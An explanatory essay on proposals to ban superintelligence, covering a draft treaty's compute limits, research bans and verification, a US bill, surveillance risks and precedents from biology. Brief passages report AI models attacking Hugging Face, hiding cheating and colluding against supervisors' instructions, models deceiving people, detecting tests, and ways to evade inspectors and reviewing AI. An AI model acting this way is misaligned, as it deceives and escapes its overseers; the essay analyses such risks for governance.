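Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could find data centres with 10,000 or more H100 chips. They are unsure about 1,000, and expect clusters of fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find. To find those, governments would have to rely on sales records, compulsory reporting and informants. New chips are easier to track, because the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced processors for AI chips, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines needed to produce them.

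Inspectors at declared sites would use cameras, measure power and network traffic, and rerun some of the declared work to check that the results matched. Training requires much more traffic between chips than running a finished model, so connecting the chips with slow cables could let an owner run models but not train them. If inspectors still couldn't tell what the chips were doing, the owner would have to switch them off.

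### Why the draft restricts research too

Scher and colleagues cite a historical trend in which better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given capability to a third each year. If the trend continued, then after *t* years a model trained within a fixed limit of 10²⁴ operations could match one that would have needed 3ᵗ × 10²⁴ operations when the limit was set.

| Years after the limit takes effect | Reduction in compute needed | What 10²⁴ operations can achieve, in operations at the start | Time for 16 H100s to match a model that first took them two years |
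| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | None | 10²⁴ | 2 years |
| 1 | 3-fold | 3 × 10²⁴ | 8 months |
| 3 | 27-fold | 2.7 × 10²⁵ | 27 days |
| 5 | 243-fold | 2.43 × 10²⁶ | 3 days |

After five years, a limit as strict as the original one would have to cover any cluster with more than about a fifteenth (16 ÷ 243) of an H100's power. Many gaming computers are more powerful than that, so governments would have to monitor people's homes or let the limit fail. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor consumer computers and consider it wrong to try, so they would restrict the research that makes such monitoring necessary.

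Progress could also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed about sevenfold by itself, a gain that normally takes nearly two years. An approach unlike current methods might need far fewer chips.

The draft therefore restricts four kinds of research:

- General training methods that would greatly increase capability or reduce the compute needed.
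- Methods for training a model across scattered sites or evading the limits.
- Better ways to manufacture AI chips.
- Designs for faster or more efficient AI chips.

The technical body would classify each restricted activity as either controlled, which governments would monitor, or prohibited. Countries could not fund, teach, publish or host prohibited research. Work on particular applications, such as drug discovery, would remain unrestricted if it did not advance AI's general abilities.

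The 243-fold figure assumes that research continues at its past rate, which is unlikely under a cap on compute. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, cites evidence that several major improvements help more or less depending on the scale of training, so researchers without large clusters would find some of them hard to develop. Scher also guesses that criminalizing the research would cut effort to 1–10% of its earlier level. If progress fell in proportion to effort, five years of research would reduce compute by at most 1.7-fold (3^0.5) instead of 243-fold.

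Progress would probably fall by less than research effort, because the remaining researchers could concentrate on the best ideas and AI could do much of the work. If progress continued at half the old rate, the five-year reduction would be about 16-fold. Even a ban that some researchers evaded would make the hardware limits last much longer, but the technical body would have to keep lowering them.

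### Who would decide, and what violators would face

An Executive Council, initially just the United States and China, would govern the agreement. It would act by consensus, and either country could veto the technical body's decisions.

A country that suspected another of cheating could request an inspection, and the suspect would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours of the council's approval. But approval requires consensus, so the United States or China could block an inspection of its own sites. This is a serious weakness because those two countries are the most able to build superintelligence in secret. Scher and colleagues partly address it by having each country run its own intelligence effort and receive everything the technical body learns. Blocking an inspection would also make the country's rival more suspicious.

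An accused country would have 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to explain itself. If the council found a violation, it could order closer monitoring, make the country give up hardware or call for sanctions. As a last resort, members could sabotage the work by hacking, seize the chips or destroy data centres by military force. They could do this even to countries that had never signed. The attacker would have to explain its action publicly, stop once the threat was gone and never annex territory. Other members would promise not to retaliate.

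A country could leave the agreement with a year's notice, but it would first have to give up or disable its large computing clusters, and it could still face attack. Scher and colleagues include the threat of attack because they think deterrence works better when the consequences are clear. However, a government might act on bad intelligence and start a war. The council would review each attack, but it would decide by consensus, so the United States or China could block a finding against itself.

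### Detecting prohibited research

Research is harder to detect than a large data centre. Scher cites an estimate that developers produced about half of the algorithmic innovations in the leading models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 with less computing capacity than eight H100s, which is half the size at which a cluster would have to be registered. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster that small. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so someone trying to advance the frontier would eventually need more chips and become easier to catch.

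Scher lists 28 measures that could help. The most useful ones depend on who is breaking the rules.

| Possible violator | Means of detection | What it could miss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A secret government project | Intelligence services and whistleblowers | A small, well-guarded data centre with loyal staff |
| A known AI company | Resident auditors, and AI that reviews code and experiments | Work on undeclared machines, or code written to fool the reviewing AI |
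| An academic or small group | Public papers, tip-offs and undercover operations | Small experiments that nobody publishes |

Whistleblowers are among the best protections against secret projects. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays them 10–30% of the penalties it collects in cases they help with, and has paid more than $2 billion since 2010. Members of an AI agreement could offer similar rewards, along with asylum for whistleblowers and their families.

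Whistleblowers are more useful when a project needs more people. Suppose each member of staff has a 1% chance of reporting the project in a given year, independently of the others. With 200 staff, the chance that at least one reports it is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%. If AI does most of the work and only ten people know, the chance falls to about 10%. Scher considers secret data centres the hardest problem, especially once AI can do research without human experts. AI already writes a lot of code, so whistleblowers may soon become less useful.

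Inspectors could also look for unfamiliar methods in the training runs they approve. A secret group might discover a better algorithm on a few hidden chips, but inspectors would see the algorithm if the group used it on a large registered cluster. They would miss it if the group also trained its models in secret.

Other measures are weaker. Companies could have employees from several departments sign statements that the company was doing no prohibited work. This would take little effort but would not stop a competent liar. Testers could look for unexplained improvements in new models, but models can increasingly detect when they are being tested. Scher remains unsure how easy verification would be and sees reasons for both optimism and pessimism.

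### Safety research, software and capabilities

A ban on research also has to be clear enough for researchers to tell in advance whether their work is prohibited. One well-known alignment method has people compare a model's answers, then trains the model to give the kind they prefer. This made models more helpful and less offensive, and helped turn them into products that millions of people wanted. A regulator judging the first experiments could reasonably have classified them as either safety research or capabilities research.

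Ordinary software raises the same problem. A program that lets distant computers share work over slow connections could help climate scientists, but it could also help someone train a model across many unregistered clusters. A faster way to multiply matrices speeds up both computer graphics and AI training.

A rule based on researchers' intentions would be easy to evade, because companies could call anything safety research. The draft judges research mainly by whether it is likely to "materially advance toward ASI" (artificial superintelligence) or undermine verification. That test is harder to evade but also harder to apply, because, as Scher admits, predicting the effects of research is inherently difficult.

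Under the proponents' proposal, researchers could ask the technical body to rule on doubtful cases, and those in high-risk fields would submit their plans in advance, much as medical researchers submit trials to ethics boards. Someone who found a better training method by accident would report it through a secure channel instead of publishing it. Scher expects automated review to be much faster than an ethics board.

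Automated review could still burden many innocent people. Suppose 100 of 100,000 projects are prohibited, and the system catches 95% of them while wrongly flagging 2% of the rest. It would flag 95 prohibited projects and about 2,000 permitted ones, so roughly 95% of the flagged researchers would have done nothing wrong. A quick human check might clear most of these researchers, but it would be risky to treat a flag as grounds for arrest.

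### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

The bill that Sanders and Casar introduced on 23 September 2026 would ban building or deploying superintelligence in the United States. According to Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, the bill defines superintelligence as a system that either exceeds human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or can plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity.

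The bill would also immediately pause work on systems trained with 10²⁵ or more operations, ten times the limit in the draft agreement. The pause would end once a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. Stan reports that companies would then need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. They would also have to submit plans before developing a system and get approval before releasing it to the public, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

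The condition for ending the pause gives a future president a lot of control over its length. A president who opposed AI could prolong the pause by leaving the department short of staff, and one who opposed the pause could shorten it by quickly filling the department with people who would write lenient rules.

*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary Sanders and Casar released before the bill's full text, proposes prison terms of up to 20 years for individuals who break the law. It compares this to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face the "corporate death penalty", a term that usually means forced dissolution. The department would supervise the destruction of any superintelligence, and the United States would seek a worldwide ban.

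Whether the ban covers existing systems depends partly on which humans they have to beat. The best current models probably outperform an average adult at most tasks that involve only reading and writing, so a prosecutor who used that comparison could argue that they are already illegal. The ban would be much less likely to cover them if they had to beat the best expert in every field. The earlier summary by Sanders and Casar set a lower threshold, covering systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so.

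Another part of the bill is more likely to apply to existing models. Roll Call reports that it would ban AI with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", including the ability to deceive humans, to modify its own functions or to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Gizmodo's *Bernie Sanders Calls for Global Ban on AI ‘Superintelligence’* quotes Sanders's office as saying the ban would also cover systems that can subvert shutdown commands. Some models can already deceive people. Axios reports that the OpenAI models that attacked Hugging Face tried to hide their cheating and told one another that they were violating their supervisors' instructions. Read literally, the ban on precursors could make many of today's models illegal, though Casar says the bill would not pause all AI systems.

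The pause depends on a compute threshold, so better algorithms would weaken it, just as they would weaken the limits in the draft agreement. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes an earlier proposal with a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, which could change only if Congress approved. If Congress took two years to act, developers who stayed below the threshold could by then get results that once required nine times as much compute. The draft agreement allows faster changes, since the head of its technical body could change a limit immediately for 30 days if waiting would be dangerous. That would give one official considerable power over a field of research.

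Congress has not passed the bill. Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026) describes it as unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress, although several employees of leading AI companies support it. One of them, Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe of OpenAI, said that superintelligence could go extremely right or extremely wrong and that "we shouldn't be playing such games". Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised the sponsors but wanted a more measured approach. If the bill does not pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, the sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

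### Freedom to inquire and publish

Scientists normally choose their own questions and publish the answers, which lets others find mistakes. Under the draft agreement, a lecturer could break the law by teaching a better way to train models. Researchers would probably also avoid permitted subjects close to the banned ones, because a mistake could end their careers or send them to prison.

American courts might not allow a ban on publishing AI algorithms. Since 1946 the United States has treated information about the design of nuclear weapons as secret, even when a private person works it out without government help. In 1979 the government sued to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article on the hydrogen bomb. It later dropped the case, so the Supreme Court never decided whether the rule violates freedom of speech. A ban on publishing algorithms would raise the same question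 and affect far more people.

Scher and colleagues reply that the ban would be narrow, because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance frontier AI, and that it would save governments from having to monitor home computers. The second claim holds only if the ban works. If some research continues despite it, governments may end up both enforcing the ban and monitoring home computers.

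### Surveillance

The draft agreement would allow American and Chinese officials to interview researchers and track where they work. Scher also considers monitoring software, undercover operations, lie detectors and secure offices where researchers could not bring their own phones.

One of Scher's measures would affect many more people. Software would scan what users type into AI models, and what the models reply, for signs of prohibited research. It would have to cover virtually every relevant cluster to give inspectors much confidence, so it would also scan the private questions of people who have never done any research. AI companies already scan conversations for some dangerous uses, but a government could use the same access to look for dissidents.

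Bostrom considered surveillance of this kind in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been beneficial or mixed, but a black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that discovers it. His example is a world where anyone could make a nuclear weapon by passing a current through metal between two sheets of glass. Among billions of people, a few would use it, and ordinary policing would catch them too late.

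Bostrom's hypothesis is that if technology keeps advancing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless societies become much better at preventing dangerous acts and at governing the world together. He does not claim to have proved this. He illustrates what sufficient policing might involve with a "high-tech panopticon", in which everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones, AI monitors the recordings, and officers respond to anything suspicious.

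Enforcing a ban on AI research would not yet require watching billions of people, since frontier training still takes huge data centres. But if the compute needed keeps falling threefold a year, AI could become more like the easily made nuclear weapon Bostrom imagines. His argument therefore supports acting while governments can still enforce a ban by monitoring a few thousand buildings.

The philosopher Émile Torres, in *Against Longtermism* (2021), cites the panopticon as an example of the extreme measures that people may consider once they put preventing extinction above everything else. Another objection is that such measures could themselves be a permanent catastrophe. The economist Bryan Caplan argued in 2008, before Bostrom's paper, that a totalitarian world government might never fall, because there would be no freer neighbours to compete with it or show its subjects a better life.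 Luke Kemp, who studies societal collapse, warns of a "stomp reflex", the tendency of governments to seize and abuse emergency powers in a crisis.

Bostrom acknowledges that surveillance and stronger global governance could make tyranny more likely, and says people have to weigh this risk against the dangers such policies would prevent. Scher warns that governments could misuse some of the 28 measures for political repression or to suppress legitimate research. To reduce this risk, Scher proposes relying on whistleblowers where possible, since they intrude little on privacy, and having software report only likely violations, with humans checking the details when necessary. These safeguards would work better in a country with independent courts than in one where the government can ignore them.

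### Power over the ban

Whoever enforces a worldwide ban on AI research would be very powerful. Under the draft agreement, the United States and China could amend the rules by agreeing with each other, while other members could only make recommendations. Sensitive sites, such as military data centres, might give foreign inspectors less access, so the organisations best able to use AI for coercion could face the least physical inspection.

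Scher and colleagues reply that the present course is worse. They estimate that if a company built a superintelligence that obeyed it, one to ten people might control the most powerful technology in the world, with little public oversight. They argue that a ban would prevent this and give societies time to build better institutions. Scher and colleagues would limit each authority to a narrow task, publish more about how officials use their authority, and have several countries share control.

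This reply applies even if alignment succeeds, because the danger then shifts from extinction to a few developers ruling everyone else. But it assumes that a ban would also stop governments from developing superintelligence. A ban that bound companies while a military laboratory kept developing it in secret would concentrate power even more than open competition would.

### What large companies might gain

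Regulation can protect large companies from competition, as David Sacks suspected when Anthropic and OpenAI asked for help to slow down. The draft agreement could do this even if no company lobbied for it. If Scher and colleagues' limits took effect today, companies could keep selling access to models already trained with more than 10²⁴ operations, but no competitor could legally train a new model on that scale. This would give an advantage to the companies that already have the best models.

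The same companies would also lose the most from a ban. They have invested heavily in data centres to train larger models, and investors value them partly for products that a ban would stop them from developing. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders presented the American bill as a way to stop "AI oligarchs from building machines humans cannot control". Newcomers could still run and slightly adapt models that developers had released for anyone to download.

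Governments could limit the advantage by regulating the prices of existing models or requiring their owners to license them to competitors. Under the American bill, the risk of regulatory capture would be greater after the pause, when the department began to grant charters. A company with hundreds of lawyers could meet complicated conditions that would ruin a small one, and its former employees might be among the few people qualified to write those conditions.

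## What earlier limits on dangerous research achieved

Since the 1970s, biologists and governments have tried several times to stop particular kinds of biological work, with mixed results. These attempts are evidence about whether people can stop a dangerous technology, which many opponents of a halt say is impossible. Sotala and Yampolskiy did not go that far, but they rejected giving up AI partly because they knew of no comparable general-purpose technology that people had given up for good. The physicists behind the Trinity test and the Brookhaven collider checked the danger and went ahead, so those cases do not show whether a halt can work.

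### The recombinant DNA moratorium

Recombinant DNA is DNA that scientists make by joining pieces from different organisms. In the early 1970s Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was working with DNA from a virus that can cause tumours. A colleague, Robert Pollack, worried that tumour genes might get into *E. coli*, a laboratory bacterium that also lives in the human gut. Berg couldn't rule this out, so he held off. But by the summer of 1973 two other researchers, Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer, had put a gene for antibiotic resistance into *E. coli*, where it worked and was copied.

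In *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, a July 1974 letter to *Science*, Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues (1974) asked scientists throughout the world to put off two types of experiment. One gave bacteria new combinations of antibiotic resistance or the ability to make toxins. The other joined DNA from animal viruses to DNA that can copy itself in bacteria. They admitted that they were worried about "potential rather than demonstrated risk" and that scientists might have to abandon worthwhile work. The signatories included Cohen and Boyer, who were furthest ahead in this research.

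Many scientists protested the moratorium, but the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* describes it as "universally observed". That is probably true of open research, but it is only a guess about secret research because nobody inspected laboratories.

The pause lasted about seven months. In February 1975 some 150 scientists met at Asilomar in California, with lawyers and 16 journalists present, and agreed, though not unanimously, that most of the work should resume. *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) set out the principle that containment should match the estimated risk. Scientists doing the safest experiments had to wear laboratory coats and could not eat at the bench, while those doing the most dangerous ones needed airlocks, filtered air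 and a shower on the way out. A few experiments remained off limits, including cloning DNA from highly dangerous pathogens and growing more than ten litres of bacteria that might make something harmful.

The scientists could restart so soon largely because they had thought of breeding weakened bacteria that would die outside the laboratory. They expected this to make the work safer by many orders of magnitude. Under the guidelines that the National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued in July 1976, some experiments had to use a strain so weak that only about one bacterium in 100 million would survive in the environment. Congress never made the guidelines law, but the NIH paid for most of the research and could withhold the money. *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences* (Imperiale and Casadevall, 2025) reports that private companies that took no NIH money complied voluntarily.

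Within a few years it was clear that the dangers were small, and the NIH loosened the guidelines. The pause itself therefore probably prevented little harm. It also did little to hold back the technology, which went on to produce human insulin and many vaccines. The guidelines have lasted half a century, and there was no proposal to replace them until August 2026, when the NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposed a policy for all biological hazards.

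Scher and colleagues cite Asilomar as evidence that scientists may accept prohibitions when they are not sure they can contain a new threat. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) concludes instead that strict early controls need not hold science back. Both are fair readings of a seven-month pause that ended in safety regulation, but neither supports a halt lasting decades. AI developers also have no equivalent of the weakened bacteria, which could not survive outside the lab. A sandbox is a barrier, like an airlock, and nobody knows how to build a superintelligence that could not survive outside one.

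### Paying for more dangerous viruses

In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, altered H5N1 bird flu so that it spread through the air between ferrets. They wanted to learn which mutations might start a pandemic. Critics feared that an altered virus would escape and start one. In January 2012, flu researchers voluntarily paused this kind of work for about a year.

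In October 2014, after a run of accidents at its own laboratories, the US government stopped new funding for experiments that could make influenza or the coronaviruses behind SARS and MERS more dangerous. It also asked researchers who already had funding to stop. This halted 21 projects, but the NIH later exempted ten. The pause ended in December 2017, once the government had a procedure for reviewing such proposals, and officials soon approved new work by Fouchier and Kawaoka.

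The US government used the pause to write rules, much as the 2023 open letter called on AI laboratories to do. It is impossible to tell whether the pause prevented an accident, because such accidents are rare and the pause lasted only three years. It applied only to people who wanted US federal funding.

The current policy is much closer to a ban. In May 2025 President Trump ordered a suspension of federally funded experiments that might make pathogens more dangerous. In July 2026 the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* made the funding prohibition permanent, subject to review at least every four years. It says that research whose risks clearly exceed its benefits "should not be undertaken domestically or abroad in any circumstance".

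The policy covers seven outcomes, among them making an organism more harmful, helping it spread or evade vaccines, letting it infect new hosts, and recreating an extinct pathogen. Research gets no federal money if it has a substantial risk of producing one of these outcomes and could seriously harm society. Research that only might meet these criteria goes to an independent board, which should answer within about 90 days. Researchers and institutions that break the rules can lose their funding and be ineligible for more for up to five years.

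Privately funded work remains largely unrestricted. The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025) notes that the United States has no general law on laboratory safety with enforceable penalties, and according to the new policy itself, stopping all such research would require legislation. The policy also leaves most work done purely on computers unrestricted, including the design of new organisms.

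Scientists have complained mainly that the definitions are vague. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has long wanted stricter oversight, thinks the policy could prove too lax or too strict, according to Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026). The immunologist Gigi Gronvall sees the policy as an attempt to discourage all research on infectious disease. About half of the 40 projects the government suspended in 2025 concern tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. In CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, Allen Segal of the American Society for Microbiology says the country should pay for safer facilities instead of prohibiting research that could help prevent and treat disease.

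A ban on AI research would face the same problem, probably in a worse form. Biologists have studied what makes a microbe dangerous for more than a century, and they still can't agree on which experiments a phrase like "enhancing the harmful consequences of the biological agent" covers. Under the draft agreement, regulators would have to judge whether work would "materially advance" superintelligence, which is a much less familiar subject.

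### The treaty that the Soviet Union broke

The Biological Weapons Convention forbids countries to develop, produce or stockpile biological weapons. It came into force on 26 March 1975, has no end date and now has 188 members. It permits research for defence and medicine. It has no provision for verification, partly because biological weapons programmes are hard to identify when a factory that grows bacteria for vaccines can also grow them for weapons.

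The Soviet Union was one of the three official custodians of the Biological Weapons Convention, along with the United States and Britain. At about the time it joined, it greatly expanded its weapons programme under cover of a civilian organisation called Biopreparat. The programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people and prepared anthrax, plague and smallpox as weapons. It also tried to use the new gene-splicing methods to make pathogens resist treatment. The secret programme was planning some of the things that Western biologists most feared as they worked out how to handle recombinant DNA safely.

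In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American officials suspected the truth but could not prove it, and the Soviet biological weapons programme continued for another decade. The decisive evidence came from Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of the programme's institutes and defected to Britain in 1989, and from President Boris Yeltsin, who admitted in 1992 that Russia had inherited an illegal programme. By then the programme had violated the Biological Weapons Convention for about 17 years.

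Ken Alibek, a deputy head of Biopreparat who emigrated to the United States in 1992, later wrote that he had believed the Americans were cheating too until he visited their old sites and found them abandoned. This kind of mistrust makes rivals race in an assurance game.

Imperiale and Casadevall consider the Biological Weapons Convention a success, because in 50 years there has been no documented case of one state attacking another with a biological weapon. The treaty may deserve some of the credit, but germs are also hard to aim, and the strongest countries had nuclear weapons to deter attacks. More importantly for AI, the treaty failed to prevent the development of a large illegal arsenal, which the world survived because nobody used it. If a misaligned superintelligence can act by itself, building one is dangerous even if nobody decides to use it, so a treaty that failed to prevent its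 development would fail altogether.

*Mutually Assured Deregulation* argues that early rules on weapons and biotechnology gave lasting advantages to the countries that followed them while constraining bad actors. The Soviet case fits only half of this claim, because the United States doesn't seem to have suffered from giving up biological weapons, but the treaty banning them barely constrained the Soviet Union, the worst offender, for 17 years.

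These treaties are also poor models for how to end a halt. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) examines agreements on nuclear weapons, biological weapons, warships and the environment, and finds that none includes specific criteria for ending the agreement altogether. They mostly explain how a single dissatisfied country may leave. That suits a ban on germ warfare, which nobody expects to become safe. But governments that wanted to resume AI development after solving alignment would have to write the conditions for ending the halt without a precedent.

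### He Jiankui's experiment

Heritable genome editing means changing the DNA of an embryo, egg or sperm so that a person's descendants inherit the change. It became much easier after 2012 with CRISPR, a tool that cuts DNA at a chosen place. *Trust in Science*, a 2017 paper on the subject, points out that scientists talked informally, published a call to stop certain uses, and then held a larger conference, just as they had in the 1970s. Berg and David Baltimore, who had signed the 1974 letter, helped write one such call.

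The conference, held in Washington in December 2015, concluded that it would be irresponsible to start pregnancies with edited embryos until the safety problems were solved and there was broad social agreement. The organisers had no power to enforce these conditions, and they did not call for laboratory research on embryos to stop. The *Statement on Superintelligence* later set almost the same two conditions for AI.

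In November 2018 He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to try to make them resistant to HIV. A third child followed. The fathers he recruited had HIV, but fertility clinics could already prevent them from passing on the virus by washing the sperm, so the children ran the risks of editing for very little benefit. Scientists around the world condemned the experiment, and in December 2019 a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison.

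China then made such experiments a crime in their own right. Françoise Baylis and colleagues found in 2020 that 75 of the 96 countries with a relevant policy prohibited starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo, and that none expressly allowed it. In the seven years after He Jiankui's announcement, nobody else reported a birth from an edited embryo. This is a good record for a technique that many laboratories could attempt. The restraint is now under some commercial pressure, because American start-ups began raising money for embryo editing in 2025. Three scientific societies responded by calling for a ten-year moratorium.

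One violation in seven years affected three children. That may be terrible for them, but the same failure rate would be intolerable for a halt on superintelligence.

### Mirror life

Many of the molecules of life come in two forms that are mirror images, like a left and a right hand. Natural proteins are built from the left-handed form of their components, and DNA from the right-handed form. A mirror bacterium would be built from the opposite forms. Immune systems recognise microbes largely by the shapes of their molecules and might fail to detect it, and the viruses and microbes that keep ordinary bacteria in check might be unable to attack it. It could then spread through people, animals and plants with little to stop it.

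Some biologists had hoped to build mirror bacteria, whose molecules would have the opposite handedness to those in natural life. Mirror proteins are promising drugs because they last longer in the body than natural ones and provoke less of an immune response. The Scientist's *Mirror Microbes Could End All Life on Earth* explains that mirror bacteria could have manufactured these proteins in bulk. The enthusiasm faded when the synthetic biologists talked to colleagues in other fields. Natural nutrients often have the wrong handedness for mirror bacteria, which might limit the danger, but a mirror version of a bacterium that lives on light and simple chemicals would hardly need those nutrients.

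In December 2024 an international group of 38 scientists published a warning in *Science* and a long technical report. They recommended that nobody create mirror bacteria unless compelling evidence showed it would be safe. According to The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror*, some of the scientists had worked towards mirror life themselves and stopped, and they believe no one is pursuing it now.

The call to halt work on mirror organisms is the closest precedent for a halt on superintelligence. Those making it include some scientists who had wanted to create the organisms. They fear a catastrophe on the scale of extinction, and they called for a halt before anybody could create one. The idea has gained support quickly. ECOticias reports that UNESCO's bioethics committee has recommended a precautionary worldwide moratorium, and that the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation and Renaissance Philanthropy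 refuse to fund attempts. The July 2026 American policy prohibits federal funding for creating mirror organisms. But Huxiu reported in September that no government had banned the work by law, and that scientists disagreed about whether it was too early to do so.

The remaining dispute is over which research to restrict. Almost everyone in the debate opposes making a living mirror microbe, but mirror enzymes and other parts are useful in medicine, and developing them also brings the microbe closer. *Mirror Life* (2025) lists a commentary in *Nature* by Ting Zhu on whether research on mirror-image molecules should also stop. In March 2026 the United Nations' scientific advisory board concluded that the ability to develop mirror life was growing and that laboratories had already built several basic parts, according to BBC Science Focus. A ban on AI capabilities research would face the same difficulty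 in deciding which work to prohibit.

Policymakers still have time to decide how to restrict mirror life. Glickstein (2026), in *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life*, says scientists might be able to create it in ten to 30 years. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) suggests first negotiating a code of conduct and voluntary commitments, which could prepare for stronger action by governments. Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026), in *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, want American policymakers to start on laws and treaties at the same time, because these take so long. Supporters of a halt on AI have less time to choose between these approaches if Amodei is right that AI may be a year or two from building its own successors.

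The mirror life case has so far shown that scientists can agree to give up something none of them can yet make. Giving it up would be harder if a laboratory were one experiment away from making it and had investors waiting.

### How AI compares

The ratings in this table are rough judgements, and those for recombinant DNA describe 1974.

| Case | Capable actors | Visibility of inputs | Commercial value | Military value | Substitutes |
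| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Recombinant DNA | Several research groups, with more soon to follow | Low: ordinary laboratory equipment | Unproven, later very large | Possible | Safer versions of most experiments |
| More dangerous viruses | Dozens of specialised laboratories | Fairly low | Small | Some | Partial: weakened strains, monitoring of wild viruses |
| Biological weapons | Many states | Low: vaccine plants use similar equipment | None | Limited, because germs are hard to control | Nuclear and conventional weapons |
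| Heritable genome editing | Many laboratories working with fertility clinics | Low | Moderate | Very small | Embryo screening, for most couples |
| Mirror life | None yet | Moderate: unusual molecules that few laboratories make | Small | Small, because it would threaten its owner too | Making mirror drugs by chemistry |
| Frontier AI | A handful of companies, mostly American and Chinese | High for large data centres, low for algorithms | Enormous | High | Existing models and narrow AI, for some uses |

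Optimists can point out that people stopped in all of these cases, at least for a time, and often before anyone had been hurt. American researchers gave up grants, Cohen and Boyer paused work in which they led the world, and most countries either had already banned the creation of gene-edited babies when the editing tool was invented or did so within a few years. These cases contradict the claim that science never holds back. AI is also easier to restrict than most of the biological research in two respects, since few companies can build it and their data centres are visible.

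Pessimists reply that nobody gave up much under these limits. The pause on recombinant DNA lasted months, couples at risk of passing on a disease can usually screen their embryos instead, and the United States renounced germ warfare while keeping thousands of nuclear warheads. When a government thought biological weapons were worth having, it broke the treaty against them on an enormous scale. Frontier AI has by far the highest commercial value in the table and a high military value, and many of its promised benefits may have no substitute.

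The pessimists' explanation fits these cases better, but it doesn't imply that restraint fails whenever the stakes are high. *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project* (Korzekwa, 2023) draws on studies of geoengineering, nuclear power and human challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine. Nuclear power was already a large industry when several countries turned against it, and Germany closed its last reactors in 2023. These countries gave up something valuable, although they could use coal, gas and later renewable energy instead. The example also shows that a successful restriction can do harm, since coal kills far more people per unit of electricity than nuclear power does.

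AI differs from these cases in who would suffer. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* looks for cases where someone passed up a valuable technology because of harm that would not directly affect them. An AI company's executives would themselves die in a human extinction, so they need less altruism to stop than a virologist or a power company does. But they have to believe in the danger without anyone having seen a superintelligence do harm, whereas people had already seen epidemics and reactor accidents.

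Any list of precedents also tends to leave out cases where restraint worked, because a technology that nobody built leaves little to remember. Few people have heard of the 1995 treaty that banned blinding laser weapons before armies were using them widely. Suppose people were tempted to build 100 dangerous technologies, built 70 and gave up the other 30. If historians remember all 70 but only six of the 30, restraint will seem to have worked in about 8% of cases (6 of 76) instead of 30%.

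Secrecy biases the count in the other direction by making some failures look like successes. If ten of the 30 apparent successes involved hidden programmes, the true success rate would be 20%. If Pasechnik had stayed at his institute and Alibek had stayed in Russia, it might still appear that every major power had kept the Biological Weapons Convention.
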